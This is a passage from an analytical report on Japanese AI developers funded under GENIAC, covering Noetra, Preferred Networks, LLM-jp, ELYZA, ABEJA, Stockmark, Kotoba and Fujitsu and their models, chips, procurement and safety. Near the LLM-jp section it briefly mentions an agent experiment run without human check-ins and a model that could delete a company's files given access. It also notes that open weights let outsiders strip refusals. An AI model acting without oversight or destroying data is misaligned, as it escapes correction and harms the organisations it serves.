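Okanohara directs the joint research project and leads model development at Noetra. He also directs one of the research areas in AIST's part of the work, and is lending Noetra engineers from the PLaMo team. (The English version of the company's announcement, Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026), has the date 16 June. That is almost certainly a slip for 16 July. The announcement refers to the government's choice of Noetra, which Jiji Press reported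 on 30 June, and Noetra and its core members made their joint announcement on 16 July.)

Noetra's chief executive is Hironobu Tamba, who previously led development of the 460-billion-parameter model Sarashina at a SoftBank subsidiary. *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026) reports that he left SoftBank for the job, but Asia Times describes him as a senior executive at SoftBank, and he probably holds both posts. Tamba told Reuters that Noetra is a last chance for Japan to matter in the coming wave of AI. According to CFi.CN's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026), he argues that the company has brought together the country's AI talent and can give Japanese firms a model that lets them keep control of their own data.

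The last-chance claim is partly plausible, because few people in Japan have trained a large model, and if Noetra fails with so many of them on board, another government is unlikely to pay for a second attempt soon. But a chief executive who depends on public money has an obvious reason to call his project the last chance. Okanohara's slides also give a reason to doubt the claim, since he estimated that the price of a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each year. If that continues, Japan could later build a model as good as today's for much less money, though it would still be behind.

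Noetra plans three stages:

- From fiscal 2026, a reasoning model that follows instructions and understands Japanese well.
- By fiscal 2028, a model that handles text, images, video and audio together.
- Around fiscal 2030, what it calls "Real-world Native AI", which should understand space and physical properties well enough for use in real-world settings.

The project will release weights to developers in Japan as it progresses. The companies' factory data matters as much as the money, because American developers can't simply collect it from the web. The investors also use this data to compete, and IDC warns that they may hold back the best of it, or pull the model towards so many different uses that it becomes "optimal for no one".

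NEDO will review performance and developments in the field each year, but its plan contains no safety target. Yoshihisa Ijiri of Noetra told a workshop in July that development would include safety features, according to GENIAC (2026). The annual reviews would be a natural place to check those features, since the model is supposed to control machines that move near people.

### Nvidia's chips and MN-Core

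Noetra will first use machines from providers based in Japan. It then plans to build a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with construction beginning in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Nvidia will also provide the central processors, network equipment and reference design (NVIDIA, 2026). Japan will therefore rely on Nvidia for nearly everything the project needs. At the launch event, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Japan not to "outsource its national intellectual capital" (GENIAC, 2026).

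If the US government blocked the chips before delivery, Noetra would have to continue with smaller or borrowed machines. If it acted after June 2028, Japan would still have the installed chips, the weights and the people who trained them, but the equipment would age quickly. IDC places the arrangement somewhere between full independence and subordination. That seems right for the model, but it overstates Japan's independence in chips, where its only control would be owning the ones it had received.

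Preferred Networks has begun to build an alternative with its own MN-Core processors. It started developing them in 2016, began using the first generation in 2020 and has sold the second since 2024. A supercomputer built with MN-Core ranked first three times in a world ranking of energy efficiency. The next product, MN-Core L1000, is due in 2027 and stacks memory directly on top of the processor to shorten the distance data travels. The company expects it to deliver ten times the performance of a graphics chip for the same money.

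The L1000 is for running models, but Noetra most urgently needs chips for training them. The L1000 could make finished Noetra models cheaper to use and ease a later shortage of Nvidia chips, but it wouldn't replace the 2028 data centre. MN-Core also depends on foreign manufacturers. TSMC of Taiwan made the first two generations, and Preferred Networks has planned a low-power chip, which draws on NEDO-funded research, around a Samsung manufacturing process. Preferred Networks also has a basic agreement with the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus and the cloud company Sakura Internet to work towards domestic AI infrastructure. If Rapidus can manufacture a future MN-Core in quantity, Japan would control much more of the first layer than it would under any of Noetra's current plans.

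### Gennai as a test of demand

A domestic model is of little use as a fallback if nobody keeps it running. In slides for the communications ministry in February 2026, Preferred Networks told a government panel that the state should be the first customer for new AI infrastructure. The government was already moving toward this with Gennai, its internal AI service. PLaMo Translate, a translation model, became available to Digital Agency staff in December 2025. It runs inside the government's cloud environment, so officials can translate documents without sending them outside it.

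Gennai's general chat function still relied on foreign models. In February officials could choose among three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one Amazon model, according to Digital Agency (2026). In May the agency signed contracts with five Japanese suppliers to try their models: NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks.

Three of the models, from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, run on Sakura Internet's cloud, the only Japanese cloud approved for central government systems. In the test, scheduled for September to November 2026, an official asks a question, the system shows answers from different models in random order without naming them, and the official picks the better one. The foreign models already in Gennai are also included (Digital Agency, *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*). The agency planned to publish a summary this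 winter and start paying for the best domestic models in fiscal 2027 (Digital Agency, *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果*, 2026).

The blind test is a good way to find out which answers officials like, and it prevents them from favoring Japanese products out of sympathy. It may be a little unfair to Preferred Networks, whose entry is PLaMo 2.0 Prime although a trial version of 3.0 came out in March. More importantly, the test can't measure the main reason for buying a domestic model, which is that it would still be available after an American export order. If PLaMo loses narrowly, the government could sensibly buy it anyway as insurance. If it loses badly, officials would probably avoid using it until an emergency, and Preferred Networks would have few users to learn from.

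The agency says it will also consider reliability and cost. *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that procurement now also considers suppliers' development histories and their compliance over training data. These checks favour developers who trained their own models, since a firm that adapted someone else's model often can't account for the original data.

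### LLM-jp and the case for publishing everything

The National Institute of Informatics goes further and publishes its training data, along with the code and weights of its models. Its director-general, Sadao Kurohashi, specializes in language processing. The models come from its LLM-jp project, which brings together researchers from universities and companies. The project's largest effort was the 172-billion-parameter model that GENIAC supported. Others can build on such work without asking permission, as Precision did.

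Kurohashi also represented the institute in a computing project that ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and aimed to make language models transparent and reliable. Transparency helps researchers make a model more reliable. If it gives a false or dangerous answer, they can look in the training data for the text behind it, whereas with only the weights they can test the model's behaviour but have to guess at the cause. Preferred Networks has proposed a more limited measure, an "AI bill of materials" that lists what went into a model. A list helps a buyer check for legal problems, but it isn't enough to repeat the training or to find one bad document among billions.

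As part of the computing project, the institute held a contest in which teams adapted LLM-jp models to solve school mathematics problems. The top three teams scored 92.3%, 84.7% and 82.9%, and all three had used computing power from the project, according to its published summary. The institute concluded that access to computing power helps, which is probably true, though the strongest teams may have been the most likely to ask for it. The winners also used distillation (training on another model's outputs), so their score doesn't come from the LLM-jp model alone.

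The contest also points to a risk of openness. If outsiders can improve a model's mathematics this much, they can use similar methods to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded. For models well behind the frontier, the benefit of being able to study them seems to justify this risk. The risk would be harder to accept for a model that could, for example, find serious software flaws as well as Mythos does.

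LLM-jp has published safety data on the same principle. Its AnswerCarefully dataset contains about 1,800 questions that call for a careful reply, each with a reference answer. People wrote both with Japanese society in mind. A developer can use some of the questions to train a model and others to test it. This helps small companies that could not afford to write their own dataset, but a public test gets easier to pass once models have been trained on its questions.

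Okanohara's safety work has focused more on rules for companies. He was on the committee for Japan's voluntary AI business guidelines by March 2024, according to slides he presented at a language-processing conference, and was still a member in April 2026. Membership reveals little about what he argued for, but he gave more detail in a talk at the Ministry of Finance. He described an experiment in which an AI agent improves a language model overnight, under instructions never to stop and ask a person whether to continue. He then advised organisations to limit what an agent can see and do, split large jobs into smaller tasks, and keep checking and intervening. LLM-jp's 1,800 questions can't replace that advice, because a model could answer them all well and still delete a company's files if given access.

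## ELYZA, ABEJA, Stockmark, Kotoba and Fujitsu: leaders who build for business customers

Three of the five remaining developers, ELYZA, ABEJA and Fujitsu, used their first GENIAC grants to adapt models from Meta or the French company Mistral. Stockmark trained its own model from scratch, and Kotoba works on speech. All five sell mainly to companies that want a particular job done, so their leaders talk more about wrong answers and confidential documents, and less about national independence, than David Ha or Daisuke Okanohara do.

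### ELYZA and the enlarged Llama

Yuya Soneoka founded ELYZA and is its chief executive. KDDI bought a majority stake in the company in spring 2024, shortly before the GENIAC work began.

According to METI's description of the cycle 1 projects, ELYZA planned a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each word, which makes it cheaper to run. In the end it enlarged an existing model instead. Its engineer Hirakawa (2025), in *Developing “Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-120B” Using Depth Up-Scaling*, described how:

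1. The team took Meta's Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers that process text one after another.
2. They copied some of the layers and stacked the copies among the originals, which gave 140 layers and 122 billion parameters. Before any new training, this model scored about 3.7% worse than Llama on ELYZA's own test.
3. They continued its pre-training for 15 days on 256 Nvidia chips, with about 160 billion tokens of text. Part of the text came from the public LLM-jp corpus.
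4. They post-trained it on about 100,000 example conversations, some written by staff and some generated by an earlier ELYZA model.

The copied layers gave the model more capacity to learn, and it soon overtook a 70-billion-parameter version in training. The team also tried adding layers that blended neighbouring ones, but that model produced only exclamation marks. The finished model outscored GPT-4 on three benchmarks, and further training on Japanese law and administrative procedures put it ahead of GPT-4 in those areas too, according to METI and NEDO. But GPT-4 was already an old model by then, and Hirakawa called the gains over ELYZA's own smaller model "relatively modest". Because the larger model is slower and costs more to run, he saw few practical uses for it beyond generating training data for other models.

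Hirakawa argues for adapting foreign models because a developer inherits their abilities, needs less computing power and can switch quickly when a better base model appears. The argument is strong for a company with customers waiting but weaker as a national strategy because the approach, like Sakana AI's Namazu, depends on developers abroad continuing to publish better base models.

ELYZA also skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of steering a model's answers towards what people prefer, because the GENIAC period was too short. It left out the alignment score on a public leaderboard because the test data for that part were not public. Neither omission matters much for a research model with few users, but a developer with six months and a performance target will tend to cut this kind of work first, and nothing in GENIAC's terms discourages it.

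KDDI's ownership has changed what ELYZA could do with a model more than how it builds one. KDDI has data centres and many customers, so a single Japanese group could host an ELYZA model and supply it to users, although it would run on foreign chips. ELYZA's published account of its project includes no view from Soneoka on sovereign AI or extreme risks, so Hirakawa's engineering argument is the closest thing to a company position.

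### ABEJA: four cycles and several foreign bases

Yosuke Okada is ABEJA's founder and chief executive. The company was founded in 2012, formed a capital alliance with Nvidia in 2017, raised money from Google in 2018 and listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in 2023, according to ABEJA (2025). It began researching language models in 2018, well before most of its Japanese competitors.

ABEJA is a listed company, but Kyo Hattori, who leads its GENIAC projects, told GENIAC that a company finds it hard to pay for research without short-term revenue, especially around the time it goes public. ABEJA expected a subsidy of 700 million yen for cycle 1, mostly for computing power.

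Its projects have become steadily narrower:

- In cycle 1, ABEJA added Japanese vocabulary to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and merged versions of it into a model with 100 billion parameters. On ABEJA's own test of answering from retrieved documents, its work beat the best Japanese model of the time by more than 10%, according to NEDO's *LLMの社会実装に向けた特化型モデルの元となる汎化的LLMに関する研究開発・事業成果概要*.
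- In cycle 2, it built three much smaller models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The best of them, with 32 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview in April 2025.
- In cycle 3, it worked on agents that can plan a long task, use other software and run on a customer's own machines. NEDO's project sheet rules out publishing any model trained on a customer's data.
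- For cycle 4, it is working with the car dealer IDOM on an agent that suggests the cause of a fault and the steps to repair it. The agent will learn from the knowledge of experienced mechanics, according to a project list from MAFF, the agriculture ministry.

ABEJA has worked on French and Chinese models, and in June 2026 it added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to its platform. It can replace one foreign base model with another while keeping the customer and the customer's data, which is close to the substitutability that the Liberal Democratic Party recommends.

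Masafumi Kinoshita, who runs corporate strategy, described overseas vendors as "complementary rather than competitive" at an event in May 2025 (GENIAC (2026)). Hattori wants somewhat more. He said Japan should at least stop relying only on APIs, which let developers use a model over the internet without holding a copy of it. The two views are compatible, since a company can adapt a foreign model's weights without renting a foreign service. Neither man called for Japan to train large models from scratch.

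Hattori's main argument for repeated public support is that know-how accumulates. A team that has built several models can tell when a customer needs its own model and when something simpler will do, and he thinks one round of GENIAC is too short to learn this. As evidence, he mentioned tasks ABEJA couldn't do in cycle 1 but could in cycle 3. He also said that models and the surrounding technology had improved in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from experience. A fairer test would be to give a newcomer the same base model and see how far behind ABEJA it finished.

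### Stockmark: fewer false answers, then better documents

Stockmark's founder and chief executive is Tatsu Hayashi. Kosuke Arima, also a founder, is chief technology officer and has usually presented the GENIAC work. In cycle 1 the company trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch on 910 billion tokens of Japanese and English, including business text it had collected itself. It wanted to reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that discourage companies from using AI for work that requires accuracy.

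The model answered 90% of Stockmark's own business questions correctly, a result METI and NEDO described as much better than ChatGPT's. This is good evidence that the model had learned more about Japanese business, but it doesn't show directly that the model fabricated less, because a model can learn more facts and still make up answers to questions those facts don't cover. To measure fabrication, Stockmark would have to count how often the model declines to answer when it lacks the facts. A 10% error rate is also too high for a customer checking a contract, unless the system shows the source of each answer.

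Stockmark published the weights in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially, so nobody abroad can withdraw them. But it had trained the model on 48 of Google's A3 cloud machines. If Google had closed its account, Stockmark would have needed another supplier of computing power to repeat the training. Training from scratch therefore secured the third of the five layers but not the first two.

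In cycle 2 the company trained a model of similar size to read charts and slides, using 2 trillion tokens and then 10 million pairs of images and text. According to METI and NEDO, it beat GPT-4o on a Japanese chart test and on a slide test that Stockmark designed. Arima said at the cycle's kickoff that he also wanted the model to handle the spreadsheet-like layouts that Japanese companies use for proposals and manufacturing documents (GENIAC (2024)).

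For cycle 3, Stockmark planned smaller models of about 30 billion parameters, including one for manufacturing documents. It hoped they would draw out tacit knowledge, meaning what experienced staff know but have never written down plainly. Stockmark had promised to train from scratch in its first two project sheets, but not in this one. In 2026 it moved further from model-building with a project on factory records and similar data in GENIAC's AI-Ready track.

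Arima explained the commercial reason to the computer supplier GDEP (2026). He said that engineers in manufacturing research spend only about 35% of their time on research and development and the rest gathering information. If that is roughly right, a tool that finds the correct drawing is worth more to a manufacturer than a slightly more capable model.

It also makes sense as a way to stay independent, because a well-organised archive of production records works with any supplier's model and stays useful after a model goes out of date, which may happen within a year. But GENIAC requires Stockmark to publish its method, so a rival could copy it, and the records belong to the manufacturers. Stockmark's lasting advantage would be the manufacturers' trust, and its offer to install its software on a customer's own premises helps to earn it. In GENIAC's event reports, Arima and other colleagues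 speak for the company, and they don't discuss sovereignty beyond the general value of a model that is good at Japanese.

### Kotoba: speech without text in between

Chief executive Noriyuki Kojima and chief technology officer Jungo Kasai founded Kotoba Technologies in July 2023 after research careers at American universities. Early on, they worked on a Japanese language model using the Fugaku supercomputer (GENIAC (2026)). GENIAC's report on the cycle 2 kickoff lists their company as "KK Kotoba Technologies Japan" (KK means joint-stock company), which confirms that it is the "KK Technologies" in METI's English list.

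Kotoba's GENIAC models take in sound and produce sound directly. A conventional interpreting system turns speech into text, translates the text and then reads it aloud. Each step adds delay, and the first loses the speaker's tone. The cycle 1 plan was for a model of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on several hundred thousand hours of Japanese and English. By cycle 3, the plan was for 8 billion parameters, 2 million hours (some of them synthetic) and seven languages. The project sheets describe pre-training by Kotoba but don't specify whether the models start from another developer's weights.

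Kasai has presented an interpreter with a delay of under half a second. Such speed can reduce accuracy, because a Japanese sentence puts its verb, and any "not", at the end. An interpreter that starts speaking at once has to guess how the sentence will end, and may have to correct itself after telling a customer that a part is safe. A buyer would therefore also need to know the error rate at that speed. Yokogawa Digital, an industrial consultancy where 40% of one department does not speak Japanese, looked at Kotoba's technology and wanted better accuracy on specialised terms.

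In cycle 3 Kotoba also aimed to make its models small enough to run on laptops and phones. That would give users more independence than any contract could, because a phone that can interpret speech offline keeps working whatever a cloud supplier or a foreign government does. It would also keep confidential meetings off other companies' servers.

Of the five companies, only Kotoba has a product with an obvious criminal use. Its software can reproduce a speaker's voice in another language, which would also help someone impersonate a chief executive on the phone. In cycle 1, Kotoba planned to give the weights of its small models to academic institutions, and to companies only under conditions. That is a more concrete precaution than most GENIAC developers have offered. GENIAC's summaries of later presentations by Kojima and Kasai mention voice cloning as a feature but no safeguards, such as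 proof of the speaker's consent or a hidden mark in the audio. The summaries are short, so Kotoba may have safeguards that they omit.

### Fujitsu: a graph of facts, and a partly Canadian model

Fujitsu is far larger than the other four. Takahito Tokita became its chief executive in 2019, and Kazushi Koga heads the platform business. Toshihiro Sonoda, then head of its AI laboratory, explained the reasoning behind its research in a June 2024 strategy briefing. He said companies could not feed generative AI their large and varied data, could not quickly make models for their own work, and struggled to keep the models within company rules and the law.

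Fujitsu's GENIAC project dealt mainly with the last problem. If someone asks which ministry oversees the agency that runs GENIAC, an ordinary language model answers from patterns it learned in training. Fujitsu trained one model to extract the facts from documents into a knowledge graph (a web of linked facts) and a second to follow the links to the answer. In this example, the links would be "NEDO runs GENIAC" and "METI oversees NEDO", and a person could check each one.

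Both models started from Mixtral. Fujitsu continued its pre-training on about 300 billion tokens, including 2.1 billion that paired ordinary text with graphs. The results, as METI and NEDO published them, are unusually mixed for a subsidised project:

| Task | Fujitsu | GPT-4 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese questions needing several facts | 82.3 | 62.9 | 72.7 |
| The same in English | 73.8 | 78.0 | 85.04 |
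| Extracting relations from Japanese documents | 68.77 | 27.4 | 68.73 |
| The same in English | 52.7 | 14.2 | 80.7 |
| Predicting Japanese legal judgments | 54.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The first result is a real advance. The third is effectively a tie with the earlier method. The last is the most awkward, because Fujitsu had chosen law as one of its fields, and the model did worse there than the much older GPT-3.5. According to the summary, the models did not yet offer the compliance and explainability required for core business use. A chain of checkable facts is useful for questions with a definite answer, but a judge also has to weigh facts against each other, and a graph doesn't record how much weight each fact should get.

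Fujitsu developed its main commercial model, Takane, with the Canadian company Cohere by giving Cohere's Command R+ additional training in Japanese. The Digital Agency still includes Takane 32B among the "domestic foundation models" in its Gennai trial, and it defines these as models developed in Japan. Under that definition, a model can count as domestic even if its most expensive training took place abroad.

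A ministry running Takane 32B on Sakura Internet's cloud, as in the trial, shows how much the label means in practice. If Cohere ended the partnership or a chip supplier stopped selling to Japan, the five layers would be affected as follows.

1. **Chips.** The installed ones keep working. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes of memory at ordinary precision, so a single large AI chip can hold it. The ministry could keep a modest service going for years with a few spares, but it couldn't expand much.
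2. **Data centres.** Sakura is Japanese, so no foreign company can close the account. A customer who ran Takane on an American cloud would lose this protection.
3. **Pre-trained weights.** The file doesn't stop working when a partnership ends. The right to use it is another matter and depends on the contract. Cohere published the weights of Command R+ for non-commercial use only, so Fujitsu could not simply fall back on the public copy, as it could with Mixtral. It would also get no newer base from Cohere.
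4. **Post-training.** Fujitsu keeps its Japanese data, its methods and its engineers. Its GENIAC project is good evidence that they can adapt another company's model. Moving Takane to a new base would still mean repeating the training and every customer's tests.
5. **The service that users reach.** Officials would notice nothing at first, provided that no part of the system calls Cohere's servers. After a year or two they would have an ageing model.

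So the ministry is well protected against a sudden interruption but poorly protected against a long one. The most valuable thing it could ask of Fujitsu is a licence that continues after a break with Cohere, ideally with the right to modify the weights. That would cost far less than training a model from scratch, but would not give Japan the experience of training one.

Cohere being Canadian also helps. An American order aimed at American developers, which is the main danger for Sakana AI's Fugu, would not automatically bind Cohere. But Cohere needs American chips too, and American export rules can apply to foreign companies because of the technology they use, so being Canadian only partly reduces the risk.

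### Safety as something a customer can complain about

For these companies, an unsafe system is usually one that gives a false answer, leaks a document or leaves nobody responsible for a mistake. A false answer can also affect people other than the customer, as a test of Fujitsu's Takane shows. In 2025 a government agency used Takane to summarise public comments, the opinions that citizens send in on proposed rules, and sort them into support and opposition. Officials judged it effective, according to Electronics Media. If Takane filed a carefully worded objection under support, neither the official nor the citizen would probably ever see the mistake. Officials could catch such errors by reading a random sample themselves, which is slow but much faster than reading everything.

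ABEJA has thought most about responsibility. Hattori said that technology alone is not enough for work where a company can't tolerate errors, and that the developer also has to plan how the system will operate after launch and who is responsible for what. The car-maintenance agent will test that planning. If the agent diagnoses a worn sensor when the real fault is in the brakes, the mechanic might replace the sensor and the car might crash. IDOM, ABEJA and the mechanic could then all blame each other. Naming the mechanic in advance as the person who decides would settle who is legally responsible. But it would protect the driver only if the mechanic knew enough to overrule the agent, and a garage might well buy the agent because it lacks mechanics who do.

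Some of the work addresses more than customers' complaints. Fujitsu used money from a NEDO programme on economic security to train a model to detect disinformation. ABCI's *偽情報対策特化型LLMの開発* reports that the model outperformed the latest cloud models on three tasks. In May 2026 ABEJA announced a Japanese model for medical paperwork, along with safety tests that took account of features specific to Japanese medicine.

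None of the five leaders discusses loss of control or catastrophic misuse in the companies' GENIAC plans, results or interviews. This is reasonable for most of their products, because a model that reads slides, or a small one some way behind the frontier, is unlikely to escape human control or to help a terrorist more than free models already do. The leaders also have little reason to raise these risks with a manufacturer who wants to know whether the software can read its drawings.

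It is less reasonable for agents. ABEJA wants its agents to plan and use tools in a company's most important operations, on machines that may have no outside connection. A foreign supplier can't switch off such a system, but it also can't watch for misuse or correct a dangerous fault remotely, so the customer has to do both. In January 2026 ABEJA also signed a contract with the defence ministry's procurement agency to study whether models that turn images and instructions into actions could drive unmanned ground vehicles. If such a model made a mistake, the vehicle would move wrongly, and a person would have to be able to stop it in time.
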